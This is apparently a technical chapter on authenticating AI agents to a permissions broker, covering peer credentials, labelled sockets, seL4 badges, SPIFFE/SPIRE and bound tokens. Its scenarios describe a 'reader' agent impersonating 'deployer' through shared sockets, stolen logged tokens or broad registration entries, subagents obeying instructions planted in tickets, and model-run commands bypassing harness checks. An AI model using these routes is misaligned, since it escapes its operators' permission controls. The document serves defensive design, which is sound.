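Most of the code that used this function checked for the error, but one path that didn't was enough to make the flaw exploitable. Kevin Backhouse, who found the flaw, reports in GitHub's *Privilege escalation with polkit* (2021) that an ordinary user could get a root command line with a few standard tools. The bug was seven years old. Buissart (2021) gives its severity as 7.8 out of 10 and lists versions 0.113 to 0.118 as affected.

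In both programs, a caller whose identity was unknown got more access than a known outsider would have. The remedy is to represent "no answer" with a separate value that never appears in the permission table. If id(c) has that value, no row matches and the broker refuses every action. The value also cannot be a real account's ID, which rules out 0. inferd has a small version of the same problem, because its macOS code records group 0 when the kernel returns no groups. This does little harm in a log, but a broker that gave group 0 special permissions would repeat polkit's mistake.

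Refusing callers can disrupt users, as it did when Thrum 0.9.0 blocked agents on macOS. But the refusals exposed the fault within a day, whereas the fallback that followed hid it for weeks. A broker can also fall back safely if it requires different evidence. POE-Component-Server-JSONUnix (2026), a server library, uses peer credentials where the operating system supports them and otherwise makes the client pass a challenge based on a cookie file.

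### When the label no longer fits the caller

Even when a lookup succeeds, `SO_PEERCRED` returns the credentials that were in effect when the caller connected, according to the Linux manual, quoted in *peercred* (Shaw, 2025). Shaw adds that they don't reflect any privileges the process gives up afterward.

A launcher might start as root, connect to the broker, switch to reader's account and then run the agent over the open connection. The broker would identify the agent as root for as long as that connection lasts. In agentd, which gives root the admin role by default, reader would become an administrator. Asking the kernel again for each message doesn't help, because it returns the same stored numbers. The launcher should switch accounts before connecting.

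The timing rule also applies when an agent checks that it has reached the real broker. According to Arch Linux, the caller sees the credentials the broker had when it began listening. The Linux manual didn't mention this case. In an exchange with Colomar (2023) on a kernel mailing list, Alexey Tikhonov reported that `SO_PEERCRED` could differ from the manual's description for a process that started as root. A broker that begins listening as root and then switches to a less privileged account may therefore still look like root to its callers.

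The kernel has a limited range of process numbers and reuses them after processes exit. Suppose reader's process 5127 sends a request and exits, and the kernel then gives 5127 to one of deployer's processes. If a broker now looks up the working directory of process 5127, it will find deployer's. The same error can happen with any other fact the broker looks up later by process number, such as a program's file name. The user number isn't affected, because the kernel stored it with the connection.

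Linux normally goes through the whole range of process numbers before reusing any, so an attacker who wanted a particular number would have to create many processes and get the timing right. The longer a program keeps a number, the more likely that number is to refer to a different process. Thrum stores each agent's process number in its identity file and treats the agent as running if a process with that number exists. If the agent crashes and an unrelated process gets the same number, Thrum could mistake that process for the agent.

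Newer Linux kernels offer a better reference through the socket option `SO_PEERPIDFD`. It returns a process file descriptor, a handle that refers only to the original process, even if a later process gets the same number. The broker gets the handle, looks up what it needs by process number, and then uses the handle to check that the original process is still running. If it is, the number can't have been reassigned during the lookup. Otherwise, the broker should discard what it found and refuse the caller.

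On macOS, the kernel can supply an audit token for the process at the other end of the connection. The token combines the process number with a version number, so a later process that reuses the number has a different token. Neither mechanism would fix Thrum's dependence on the working directory, because both would correctly identify a process that had deliberately moved into another agent's worktree.

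A Unix process can pass an open socket to another process. Apple's *bsd/man/man4/unix.4* describes how one program sends a descriptor (its handle for an open file or connection) through a socket and the other receives it. A program can also inherit open sockets from the program that started it. In either case, the kernel keeps the credentials of the process that originally connected. If reader gets deployer's socket, the broker will treat reader's requests as deployer's, and a process file descriptor will still refer to deployer.

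A reader agent can't take the socket from a well-isolated deployer agent, so the main danger is that a program will carelessly let another program inherit its socket. For example, a harness might connect to the broker and then start a shell for the model's commands with that connection still open. The commands could then send any request over it, bypassing any checks the harness applies to tool calls. Programs can prevent this by marking the socket "close-on-exec", which makes the kernel close it when the process starts running a different program.

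## Giving each agent its own connection

A broker doesn't have to find out who opened a connection if a trusted program made the connection for a particular agent. That program is the launcher, which starts the agents. On one machine, it can work like this:

1. The launcher creates a socket pair, which is two sockets already joined to each other.
2. It gives one end to the broker and records that this end belongs to reader.
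3. It starts reader in a sandbox that contains the other end and no other route to the broker.
4. It repeats these steps for deployer with a new pair.
5. The broker treats everything that arrives on reader's pair as reader's.

In this Python sketch, the launcher and the broker are one program, and `command` starts the agent inside its sandbox:

```python
import socket, subprocess

AGENTS = {}

def launch(name, command):
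    ours, theirs = socket.socketpair()
    AGENTS[ours] = name
    subprocess.Popen(command, pass_fds=[theirs.fileno()],
                     env={"BROKER_FD": str(theirs.fileno())})
    theirs.close()

def identify(conn):
    return AGENTS[conn]
```

The environment variable only identifies which open socket the agent should use. If reader sends its message with "deployer" in the `caller` field, `identify` still returns "reader" and the broker refuses the release. The launcher recorded the name before reader ran any code, so the broker doesn't need to inspect a process or rely on a lookup that can fail, as Thrum's did on macOS.

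The launcher can also give each agent its own socket file, such as `/run/agents/reader/broker.sock` for the agent named reader. The broker listens on every agent's file and labels each connection by the file it came through. The launcher makes only reader's directory visible in reader's sandbox, so reader can open any number of connections and the broker will label them all as reader's.

Some launchers already do part of this. AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)* describes a launcher that fixes an agent's sandbox policy before the agent starts, so the agent can't reinterpret it from inside. The launcher can block all internet connections while allowing selected Unix sockets. An operator would still have to add the labelled sockets.

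### Badges in seL4 and KeyKOS

seL4 has this kind of labelling built into its kernel. It is a microkernel, which means that it leaves most services to ordinary programs, and those programs exchange messages through objects called endpoints. To use an endpoint, a program needs a capability, an entry in a table that the kernel keeps. The entry names the endpoint and lists what the program may do with it. The program refers to the entry by its position and can't edit it.

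Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, explain that a program can mint a new endpoint capability from an existing one and attach a badge, a number of its own choosing. A launcher could use this as follows:

1. It creates an endpoint for the broker and keeps the original capability, which has no badge.
2. It mints a capability with badge 1 for reader and another with badge 2 for deployer.
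3. It puts each one in the right agent's table.
4. When reader sends a message, the kernel delivers the message to the broker and puts the number 1 in the broker's badge register.

Following the seL4 Foundation's example code, the broker receives the badge in a variable separate from the message, and can use it to look up the name:

```c
seL4_Word badge;
seL4_Recv(endpoint, &badge);
const char *caller = agents[badge];
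```

Reader controls the words in its message, but they can't set the badge. Reader can't see the badge either, because the number appears only at the receiving end. The launcher should therefore give agents the right to send on the endpoint but not to receive on it. An agent with the right to receive could see badges and collect messages meant for the broker.

Reader can't change its badge by copying the capability, because every copy has the same badge. The kernel also doesn't let a holder remove or replace a badge, or derive a capability with a different one. Only a program with an unbadged capability can choose a badge, so the launcher must never give an agent an unbadged capability.

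The kernel treats badge 0 as no badge, so `agents[0]` must mean "refuse". Polkit did the opposite when it took 0 for root. On 32-bit machines, the kernel keeps only the lowest 28 bits of a badge and silently ignores the other four, so two agents whose badges differed only in those four bits would look like the same caller.

L4, the kernel family that seL4 comes from, originally used something closer to peer credentials. Programs sent messages directly to threads (single lines of execution within a program), and the kernel guaranteed the sender's identity. Heiser (2019), in *Microkernel D&I*, notes that this was useful for authentication. But it needed thread numbers that were unique across the whole system, which gave programs a covert channel, a way to leak information through something not meant for communication. Clients also had to know how a server organised its work. Heiser (2013) shows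 that a client might have to choose among a server's threads itself, and that the reply could come from a different thread than the one it called. Endpoints replaced the thread numbers, and badges then let a server tell its clients apart using numbers that mean something only to that server.

KeyKOS, an operating system that began running commercial applications in 1983, had a smaller version of the same mechanism, with capabilities called keys. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1990) explains that a program creating a key for sending messages to a service also chooses a "data byte", which the kernel delivers with every message sent through that key. Programs can duplicate the keys they hold but can't forge new ones, according to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues). A byte has only 256 values, so a service with thousands of clients can't give each client a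 different one. The Nanokernel paper suggests using the byte to sort clients into service classes or privilege levels.

These labels are only as reliable as the kernel that delivers them, and the evidence for seL4's reliability is unusually strong. Heiser and Elphinstone's *L4 Microkernels* describes seL4 as the first operating system kernel to undergo complete formal verification of its implementation, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone also prove that seL4's access control model can keep subsystems isolated from each other. Neither proof covers mistakes by the launcher, so if it mints badge 2 for reader, the kernel will still deliver that wrong identity.

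### MCP servers on standard input and output

Many MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent already have a private connection. The harness starts the server as a child process, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. Other programs don't normally have access to these channels, so the server can treat every request as coming from the harness that started it.

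The server still can't identify that agent from the pipe alone. The client name in each request is only a claim, and so is a setting such as `AGENT_NAME=deployer`, because the harness also chose the server's command line and environment variables. The server could look up its parent process, but that would rely on the kernel's process records rather than the pipe.

The problem is that the agent starts the server, whereas in the launcher design a trusted program starts the agent. An operator can fix this by having the launcher start both and connect them. Alternatively, the MCP server can be a small relay that forwards each request to the broker over the agent's labelled socket. The relay doesn't need to be trustworthy, because even if reader rewrote it completely, the requests would still reach the broker as reader's.

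If several agents share a client, the server can't tell which agent sent a request. Suppose one harness runs reader and deployer as two conversations and sends both agents' tool calls through one MCP client. The server receives a single stream of requests, and their ID numbers don't identify the conversation. If the harness adds the agent's name, the server can't verify it.

When two agents share a connection, the server must give both the same permissions. The harness could instead start a separate server for each agent, which would allow different permissions and credentials. But the separation would depend on the harness sending each call to the right server, and an agent that can run code in the harness's account may be able to interfere with this routing.

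### How an agent can get another's connection

The broker identifies an agent by the labelled socket it uses, so the design fails if reader gains access to deployer's socket. The simplest way for this to happen is a configuration mistake, such as putting both agents in one sandbox to save memory, or making all of `/run/agents` visible when reader needs only its own directory. Reader's code can then open deployer's socket file and send the broker a request to release the billing package, and the broker will approve it as if it came from deployer.

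Running the agents without sandboxes under one account has the same effect, since file permissions can't separate them. A socket pair has no file to open, but one agent may still be able to use another's connection. Linux lets a process copy another's open socket if it has permission to debug that process, and processes under the same account often have that permission.

Deployer could also pass its connection to reader over any Unix socket they share, perhaps because of text its model read in a ticket. Any requests reader then sends over that connection arrive with deployer's label.

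seL4 lets the launcher prevent this. A message can carry a capability only if the sender's endpoint capability includes a right called Grant. Without it, the kernel delivers the data and leaves the capability behind. The launcher can therefore connect deployer to reader without Grant, so that they can exchange text but not capabilities. It has to check replies as well. If reader calls deployer, deployer's reply can carry a capability when the one deployer uses to receive calls includes Grant.

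Agents do need a weaker right, GrantReply, on their connection to the broker. If an agent with neither right makes a call, the kernel delivers the request and then suspends the agent, so it never gets an answer.

Even with these restrictions, deployer can still become a confused deputy if it acts on a message from reader.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. Suppose deployer starts one to summarise tickets before a release. The launcher can't mark deployer's socket close-on-exec, because deployer would then lose the socket on startup. If deployer's harness doesn't mark it afterwards, the subagent may inherit it. If the subagent then follows an instruction in a ticket to release the billing package, its request will be labelled "deployer" and the broker will approve it.

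SHADI's developers found a related problem in how it delivered secrets to agents. SHADI used to put a secret in an open file descriptor that the agent inherited. A process keeps such descriptors when it switches to running a different program, so the wrong program could have received the secret. On macOS and other Unix systems, AGNTCY replaced this with a single-use fetch from a broker. The broker checks the exact program, verifies the process and requires a random value issued for that launch. It can also deliver a secret to a named child program without showing it to the parent.

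A launcher could treat connections the same way and give each subagent a new one with its own label. In seL4 this is the only way to get a new label, because deployer can't change the badge on its own capability. The rule stops deployer from giving itself a "reader" badge, but it also means deployer needs the launcher whenever the broker has to recognise a subagent separately.

Some harnesses run subagents as extra conversations in the same process. Separate sockets don't help much there, because the same program holds all of them and selects which one to use.

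### Turn's identity handles

Turn, a programming language for agents released in March 2026, uses the word "identity" slightly differently, for a feature that lets a program use a password or access token without exposing it to the language model (Kizito, 2026). For example, a program runs `grant identity::oauth("stripe")` to get access to the payment company Stripe. Turn's virtual machine, the trusted program that runs Turn code, returns a handle of a special type that the code can't convert to text, save as JSON or pass to an output tool. When the program makes a web request with the handle, the virtual machine reads the real token from an environment variable and adds it to the request.

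This is much like a broker holding credentials for its agents. If a planted instruction tells the model to print its Stripe token, the program has no token to print. But the handle contains only the name "stripe" and doesn't identify the agent using it. Two agents that request the handle would use the same environment variable, so Stripe would receive the same token from both. Kizito doesn't describe a rule for deciding which agents may have which handles.

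Kizito's evaluation asks whether the token stays hidden even from a hostile program. Four automated tests address this, and all of them pass:

- Printing the handle shows `<identity stripe>`.
- The program's memory contains the provider's name but not the token.
- The handle doesn't carry the confidence score that Turn attaches to a model's answers.
- Requesting the same provider twice produces two independent handles.

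The first two are evidence that ordinary use doesn't expose the token. None of the four involves a hostile program or a live model trying to extract it, so the evaluation doesn't answer the question it was designed to answer.

Such a test could try at least two attacks. Turn's library for reading environment variables requires its own handle, and a program with that handle might be able to read the Stripe token directly. A program might also attach the Stripe handle to a web request to an attacker's address. Kizito doesn't mention a check that the address belongs to Stripe, and without one the virtual machine would send the attacker the token.

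### Labelled connections or peer credentials

Peer credentials usually distinguish user accounts, but a labelled connection can distinguish anything the launcher starts separately, including two copies of reader working on different tickets under one account. The labels are reliable only if the agents can't reach each other's sockets. An operator who gets that isolation from separate accounts could use the account numbers as identities instead, so labels are more useful when each agent already has its own sandbox.

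Labelled connections also take more work to set up than peer credentials. With peer credentials, the operator creates an account for each agent and records its number, and any program started under that account can connect. With labelled connections, every agent has to start through the launcher, including one that a developer would normally start by typing a command. The launcher also has to check who is making each request, because otherwise reader could get deployer's identity by asking it to start a program as deployer. Peer credentials are a sensible way to do this check.

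Peer credentials handle restarts better than socket pairs, because an agent's account number stays the same when the agent or the broker restarts. With socket pairs, if the broker crashes, its end of every pair closes, and the launcher has to give each agent a new connection or restart the agent. Socket files avoid most of this work, because the broker can listen at the same paths again and the agents can reconnect. The launcher should make the agent's directory visible in the sandbox, not just the socket file. Otherwise, the sandbox may still contain the old file after the broker deletes and recreates it.

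KeyKOS saved the state of the whole system every few minutes, including running programs and their keys, so connections and their labels survived a power failure. Bomberger and colleagues report that the developers pulled the plug on demand at a 1990 trade show, and the system was working again within 30 seconds of the power returning.

Stopping an agent may not close its connection, because a child process may still hold the socket. SHADI kills the agent's whole process group, but a child that has moved to its own group would survive. With a socket pair, the broker can close its own end, which disconnects every process that holds the other end. Similarly, in seL4, if the launcher keeps deployer's badged capability and gives deployer a copy, it can later revoke every copy without affecting reader. Grosvenor and Walker also describe a way to cancel waiting messages that carry a particular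 badge, which the launcher could use before giving that badge to another agent.

With socket files, the broker can combine the two methods by checking that the account matches the label. If a configuration mistake leads reader, running as user 1001, to open deployer's socket file, the broker refuses the connection because that file is assigned to user 1002. The check doesn't work for a socket pair, because the kernel reports the credentials of the launcher that created it. It also doesn't detect when deployer opens a socket and passes it to reader.

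## Certificates issued to a verified program

If reader and the broker run on different machines, the broker's kernel can report only the network address and port of the other end of the connection. Reader's own kernel records which process opened the connection, but the broker cannot query it. Reader therefore has to present evidence of its identity, usually a certificate, which is a signed statement that links a name to a cryptographic key.

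### How mutual TLS identifies both ends

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, can also prove who is at each end of a connection. To prove its name, a program signs data with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate authority, which is an issuer that the other end trusts, signs a certificate containing the program's name and public key.

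On an ordinary website, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too:

1. The broker sends reader its certificate and signs this connection's opening messages with its private key.
2. Reader checks the certificate and the signature.
3. Reader sends its own certificate and signs the opening messages with its own private key.
4. The broker checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that it hasn't expired and that reader's signature matches the public key in it.
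5. The broker takes the name from the certificate and looks it up in the permission table.

The name in the certificate is id(c). Reader sends the certificate, but it can't alter the name without invalidating the authority's signature. It could send a copy of deployer's certificate, which isn't secret, but it couldn't produce the signature in step 3 without deployer's private key. Replaying an old signature fails because the opening messages contain fresh random values.

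The broker needs a list of the authorities it trusts. SPIFFE, a set of standards for identifying programs, calls this list a trust bundle. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who tampers with the list can create any identity and have the receiver accept it. The list therefore needs the same protection as the permission table.

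Reader's check in step 2 is often weaker than the broker's in step 4. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, says that a client often can't tell which name to expect in a server's certificate because it knows the server only by an address. The client may then check only that the certificate comes from the right organisation. Any agent with a valid certificate could pose as the broker to such a client if it could redirect the client's connection. The draft's remedy is to record explicitly which name belongs to which address.

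### Getting a certificate without a secret

The certificate authority must verify that the program receiving reader's certificate is reader. An operator could install a password in reader for this purpose, but IETF's *Workload Identity* (2026) notes that such passwords can be stolen and take work to install and replace.

SPIFFE and SPIRE, the main software that implements it, avoid the password by having trusted components inspect the program. SPIRE has a central server, which acts as the certificate authority, and a daemon on every machine called the SPIRE agent, which contains no language model. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process for a machine rented from Amazon's cloud:

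1. The SPIRE agent asks Amazon for a document that identifies the machine and sends it to the server.
2. The server checks the document with Amazon and issues the SPIRE agent a certificate of its own.
3. The SPIRE agent downloads the registration entries for its machine. Each entry gives a name and the properties a program must have to receive it.
4. The SPIRE agent obtains certificates for those names and stores them.
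5. The SPIRE agent opens a Unix socket, and a program connects to ask for its certificate.
6. The SPIRE agent gets the program's process number from the kernel and looks up other properties, such as its user number, its container image or its Kubernetes service account. (Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines, and a service account is the account it assigns to a program.)
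7. The SPIRE agent compares these properties with the registration entries and returns the matching certificate.

Steps 1 and 2 establish which machine is calling. Outside a cloud, the machine can instead identify itself with a private key in a security chip, or an administrator can give the SPIRE agent a single-use token. That token is a secret, but the administrator does not give it to reader.

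The SPIFFE standard prohibits the interface in step 5 from requiring a password, because a program that has just started shouldn't need to hold a secret. The method used to identify the program must not require its active participation. The standard suggests inspecting the process or placing a separate socket in each container. The second method is the same as the labelled-socket design. If the caller matches no entry, the interface should return an error, so an unknown program gets no identity.

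Every request to the interface must include a fixed header, `workload.spiffe.io: true`. This blocks an attacker who can trick a program into contacting a local address but can't choose the headers the program sends. An AI agent's web-fetching tool might be vulnerable to that trick. The header isn't secret and doesn't identify anyone. An AI agent that can run its own code can add it, and the SPIRE agent will then inspect that AI agent like any other caller.

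The name in the certificate comes from step 6. If the SPIRE agent misidentifies the process, the server signs the wrong name, which then looks valid to every broker on the network. The kernel and the other local components the agent consults have to be trustworthy for the same reason as with peer credentials. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, showed that an attacker with root access to a machine can obtain the identities of other programs there, so operators should treat every identity assigned to a compromised machine as stolen.

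### Registration entries for reader and deployer

Suppose both agents run on a machine that the operator has named `agent-host`, reader as user 1001 and deployer as user 1002. The operator registers them with two commands, following the format in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*:

```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/agent-host \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/reader \
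    -selector unix:uid:1001

spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/agent-host \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/deployer \
    -selector unix:uid:1002
```

The parent ID specifies where the program may run, the SPIFFE ID is the name in its certificate, and each selector is a property that the SPIRE agent must find in the program. A process with user number 1002 on another machine gets no certificate under the second entry because the parent ID doesn't match that machine.

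When reader's process connects, the SPIRE agent finds that it runs as user 1001. The agent returns the certificate for `spiffe://example.org/reader`, along with the private key and the trust bundle. The broker's permission table can use that full name, or the operator can record that it means "reader". SPIRE doesn't maintain the table. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, published by CNCF, which hosts both projects, states that SPIFFE and SPIRE don't enforce access policy or manage entitlements centrally.

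Write E for the selectors in an entry and W for the properties of the calling process. As Unit 42 explains, the entry matches if

$$E \subseteq W$$

so an entry with fewer selectors matches more programs. Suppose the accounts of both agents belong to group 1000, and the operator carelessly writes deployer's entry with only `unix:gid:1000`. Reader now matches both entries. According to Cappos and colleagues, SPIRE gives a program every identity it qualifies for, so reader would receive both certificates and could choose to connect as deployer.

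Operators can easily make the checks for an identity too broad. One example in *Registering workloads* names an identity after a Kubernetes service account but checks only the namespace, a group of programs that may use several accounts. An operator who copied this command would give the identity to every program in the namespace. The command seems to be missing its last line, and the corresponding example in SPIFFE's getting-started guide checks both the namespace and the service account.

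The selectors also have to distinguish the agents in question. *Agent plugin*, a page of SPIRE's documentation, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* list several kinds:

| Property checked | Agents it can't distinguish |
|---|---|
| User or group number | Agents that run under the same account or group |
| Path or hash of the program file | Agents whose harnesses run on the same interpreter |
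| Docker image | Copies of one container image |
| Kubernetes namespace and service account | Programs that share both |

The hash can mislead, though it looks like the strictest of these. On Linux, *Agent plugin* finds the program file through the kernel's link to the running executable. If the harness is a Python script, that file is the Python interpreter, so any Python script on the machine would have the same hash. Even for a compiled harness, the hash wouldn't cover the model, the system prompt or the ticket the agent has just read.

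### Whether this suits short-lived agents

Many agents exist for a single task, and some start other agents to help. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, argues that SPIFFE and SPIRE need dedicated infrastructure and take too long to issue certificates for such agents, and that a certificate used for an MCP tool call has no mapping to the agent's identity in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The paper proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) instead.

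Prakash doesn't measure how long SPIRE takes to issue a certificate. His timings are for AIP's own tokens:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Verify a simple token, in Rust | 0.049 ms |
| Verify a simple token, in Python | 0.189 ms |
| Added to an MCP call over local HTTP | 0.22 ms |
| Added to a task delegated between two agents | 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms |

The models' work took almost all of the 2,749 ms, averaged over ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These numbers show that AIP is fast, but they also weaken the objection to SPIRE, because a certificate that took 100 ms to issue would have added less than 4% to the task's running time.

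The delay also depends on whether the agent needs a new name. SPIRE obtains certificates in step 4, before any program asks for them. If the operator has registered reader and starts a hundred short-lived copies of it under the same account, each copy waits only for the local inspection, but all hundred have the same name. Giving each copy its own name means creating a new entry, waiting for it to reach the right machine and obtaining a certificate. Under the SPIFFE standard, a program that starts before its identity is ready gets an error and can retry. The documentation for Istio, a system for managing connections between services, describes an add-on that creates entries automatically, so nobody has to create them by hand, but each copy still has to wait.

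AIP avoids this wait because the parent agent creates a key for its subagent and signs a token that limits what the subagent may do. The token shows the broker that the parent vouched for the holder of the key. But nothing independent of the two agents has inspected the subagent's process, so AIP lacks the evidence that SPIRE was designed to provide.

Prakash's objection about protocols is sound but narrower than it first appears. A program can use the same certificate for any connection that supports mutual TLS, and A2A allows it. But there is no standard way to link the name in the certificate to the agent card, the description that an A2A agent publishes about itself. Otsuka and colleagues note that agent cards are self-declared, so the operator has to record which certificate belongs to which card.

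Despite his objections, Prakash accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for long-running programs in Kubernetes, and lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as production users. That use isn't specific to AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues give a closer example, reporting that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production with newer IETF work and OAuth, a widely used system for granting access. They rate SPIFFE and its IETF counterpart as the most mature option for authenticating agents, and the only one of the ten standards and guidelines they assessed that is ready for production. But when they wrote in April 2026, the IETF draft that applies this approach to agents still had "TODO Security" instead of a security analysis.

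South recommends SPIFFE as a model for agents inside one organisation because it replaces fixed API keys with short-lived certificates. South expects companies to start by treating an agent like any other service and adding details such as its model and version to its identity. But SPIRE requires control of the machines it inspects, so a company can't use it to inspect a supplier's machines.

SPIRE can connect two organisations by exchanging their trust bundles. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, points out that this means trusting the other organisation as a whole. A broker can still limit permissions to one of that organisation's agents, but it has to rely on the organisation to ensure that the right program holds the agent's certificate. Segat nevertheless considers SPIRE the best system to build on, and proposes extending it so that a broker can examine evidence about the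 specific remote program. He hasn't built this extension. His planned evaluation would measure how quickly changes spread between organisations, but not how long a new agent waits for a certificate.

Several of these sources have an interest in the conclusions they reach. Prakash is promoting a rival protocol, AIP, which is the identity layer for an agent runtime that also hosts his other work. His comparison gives AIP full marks on all seven properties he selected. WorkOS, which sells login and identity services, supported the completion of South's paper. Teleport, which sells workload identity, argues in *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* that SPIFFE can't show that an agent is acting for a particular person, a gap it has an interest in emphasising. SPIFFE's documentation comes from the project itself. Prakash's judgement that SPIFFE works well for known programs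 on infrastructure that one organisation controls is the most credible, because it goes against his own interest. The claim that SPIFFE is too slow for short-lived agents still needs a measurement.

### Who else can obtain or use the name

Like peer credentials, SPIRE can't distinguish the reader from the deployer if they share a harness process or run in one container under one account. Separate accounts inside the container would let SPIRE distinguish them, as long as the entries check user numbers.

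Code that the model writes raises the same problem. If deployer's harness runs the model's shell commands in its own container and under its own account, a command can connect to the SPIRE agent's socket, pass the inspection and receive deployer's certificate and private key. The command can then bypass the harness, just as it could with an inherited socket. An operator can prevent this by running commands under a different account or in a sandbox that doesn't contain the socket.

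Some programs connect through a proxy that handles certificates for them. Cappos and colleagues treat the program and its proxy as one workload because they usually share a security boundary. Any other process that can reach the proxy can then make requests under that program's identity without having the key.

Anyone who can edit registration entries controls which identities programs receive. They could add an entry that gives user 1001 the name deployer, and reader would soon have a valid certificate to release software. On Kubernetes, *Registering workloads* says that administrators commonly edit entries by running a command inside the SPIRE server's container, so anyone with permission to run commands there can probably edit them too.

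An agent may be able to get another program's certificate without editing an entry. An agent that releases software on Kubernetes often has permission to start new containers. If it can also choose a container's service account, it can select one that belongs to a more powerful program. SPIRE will then issue that program's certificate to whatever runs in the container, because it matches the program's entry. The operator therefore has to restrict both who can edit the entries and who can assign the properties they check.

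Mutual TLS proves that the other end of the connection can use a private key, not that the other end is the process SPIRE inspected. SPIRE gives the key to the program, which can leak it, and a copy works from any machine that can reach the broker. SPIRE limits the damage by issuing short-lived certificates, and a thief who wants a new one has to pass the inspection. As Segat notes, SPIRE lets certificates expire instead of revoking them, so deleting the entry for deployer leaves its existing certificate valid until it expires. TLS checks the certificate when the connection opens, so a broker that keeps connections open for hours has to close them itself when the certificate expires.

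## Tokens that can be copied and tokens tied to a connection

Many brokers never receive a client certificate. The agent may not have one, or a load balancer may end the TLS connection before the request reaches the broker. These brokers usually identify an agent by a signed token, a piece of text that the agent sends with every request. Reader can't forge such a token, but if it gets deployer's token, it can send a copy.

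### What a signed token contains

The usual format is the JSON Web Token (JWT). It has a header that names the signing method and key, a payload, and a signature. The payload of deployer's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-issuer",
  "sub": "deployer",
  "aud": "release-broker",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "jti": "a81f"
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the service that signed the token, and the subject, `sub`, is the agent the token describes. The audience, `aud`, is the service that should accept the token. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 11:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. The last field, `jti`, is a serial number.

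The signature covers the header and payload, so the reader agent can't change the subject of its own token to "deployer", just as it couldn't alter the name in a certificate. But the format doesn't encrypt the payload, so anyone who has the token can read it.

The broker also checks the token's issuer, audience and expiry. Without the audience check, any service that received deployer's token, such as a ticket server, could forward it to the release broker and pass for deployer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids MCP servers from accepting tokens that the issuer didn't create for them.

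### Deployer's token in a log

Suppose deployer's harness writes every failed request to a log file, headers included, and reader's work includes summarising errors.

1. Deployer asks the broker to release a package. The request times out, and the harness logs it along with the token.
2. Reader opens the log and finds the token.
3. Reader connects to the broker and asks it to release the billing package, with deployer's token in the `Authorization` header.
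4. The broker checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, which are all correct.
5. The broker reads "deployer" in the subject, finds the row (deployer, release, software) and releases the package.

Everything in the token is true, and its signature proves who issued it, but the broker treated the signature as proof of who sent it. Because the token is part of the message m, the broker identified the sender by computing id(m). The token is a bearer token because reader can use a copy of it to produce the same m as deployer.

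Operators can make theft less likely and a stolen token less useful. Anthropic's Claude Tag service, in which each agent belongs to one Slack channel, gives its agents tokens that last ten minutes. Anthropic can't revoke a token before then and lets verifiers allow up to 60 seconds for clock differences, so a stolen copy could work for about 11 minutes. Anthropic tells operators to log the token's subject and their decision, but never to put the token itself in a log or an error message.

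A broker might also try to catch copied tokens by refusing any token whose serial number (`jti`) it has seen before. This doesn't work for Claude Tag, because Claude reuses the same token for about five minutes of requests to one gateway. Anthropic warns gateways not to treat a repeated `jti` as an attack.

### One issuer for many organisations

A broker can also admit the wrong agent even when no token has been stolen. Anthropic uses one issuer for every organisation on Claude Tag, so the signature and issuer show only that a token came from Anthropic. The audience identifies the token's destination, so it doesn't show which organisation sent it. Tokens for Amazon's cloud, for example, have the same audience for every organisation.

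Suppose a company lets its Claude agents use an Amazon account but forgets to check the token's subject. An agent from another organisation could then present its own valid token and pass the signature, issuer, audience and expiry checks. It would presumably still need the account and role names, but those aren't meant to be secret.

The subject prevents this because it contains an organisation ID and an agent ID. In Python, a gateway's checks might look like this:

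```python
import jwt

def identify(token, key):
    claims = jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["ES256"],
                        issuer=ISSUER, audience=OUR_GATEWAY,
                        leeway=60, options={"require": ["exp"]})
    if claims["sub"] not in OUR_AGENTS:
        raise PermissionError
    return claims["sub"]
```

The library performs the first four checks once the programmer has configured them. As Anthropic points out, libraries don't check the subject, so the gateway's own code has to do it.

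The strictest form of this check compares the subject with a list of known agents. The minimum Anthropic accepts is a check that the subject begins with the organisation's full prefix, up to and including `/agent/`. A shorter prefix would be dangerous, because a check for `org_12` would also match `org_123`. Even the full prefix admits every agent in the organisation, including agents in channels created later. If the reader and the deployer both belong to one company, the gateway must check their exact subjects to give them different permissions.

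The exact list takes more work to maintain, because deleting and recreating a Slack channel produces an agent with a new ID. The list must also include a reserved test agent, which Anthropic's console uses to check that the gateway works. The gateway has to return a successful response to this agent but give it no access, so being on the list can't by itself give an agent access.

### Tying a token to a private key

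A copied token becomes much less useful if the sender must also prove that it holds a private key. RFC 8705, an internet standard, does this with certificates. The issuer puts a hash, or short fingerprint, of deployer's certificate in the token. Deployer connects to the broker using mutual TLS, and the broker accepts token t on connection c only if

$$h(t) = \text{SHA-256}(\mathrm{cert}(c))$$

where h(t) is the hash in the token and cert(c) is the certificate from the connection. If reader sends the copied token over its own connection, the broker hashes reader's certificate and finds a mismatch. Sending deployer's certificate instead wouldn't help without its private key.

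The deployer could use a SPIFFE certificate to tie a token to a connection. But SPIRE replaces certificates frequently, and each new certificate has a different hash, so the deployer would need a new token each time.

RFC 9449 doesn't require mutual TLS. Its mechanism, DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), works in the request itself:

1. Deployer creates a key pair, and the issuer puts a hash of the public key in deployer's token.
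2. For each request, deployer signs a proof that contains the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a random ID and a hash of the token.
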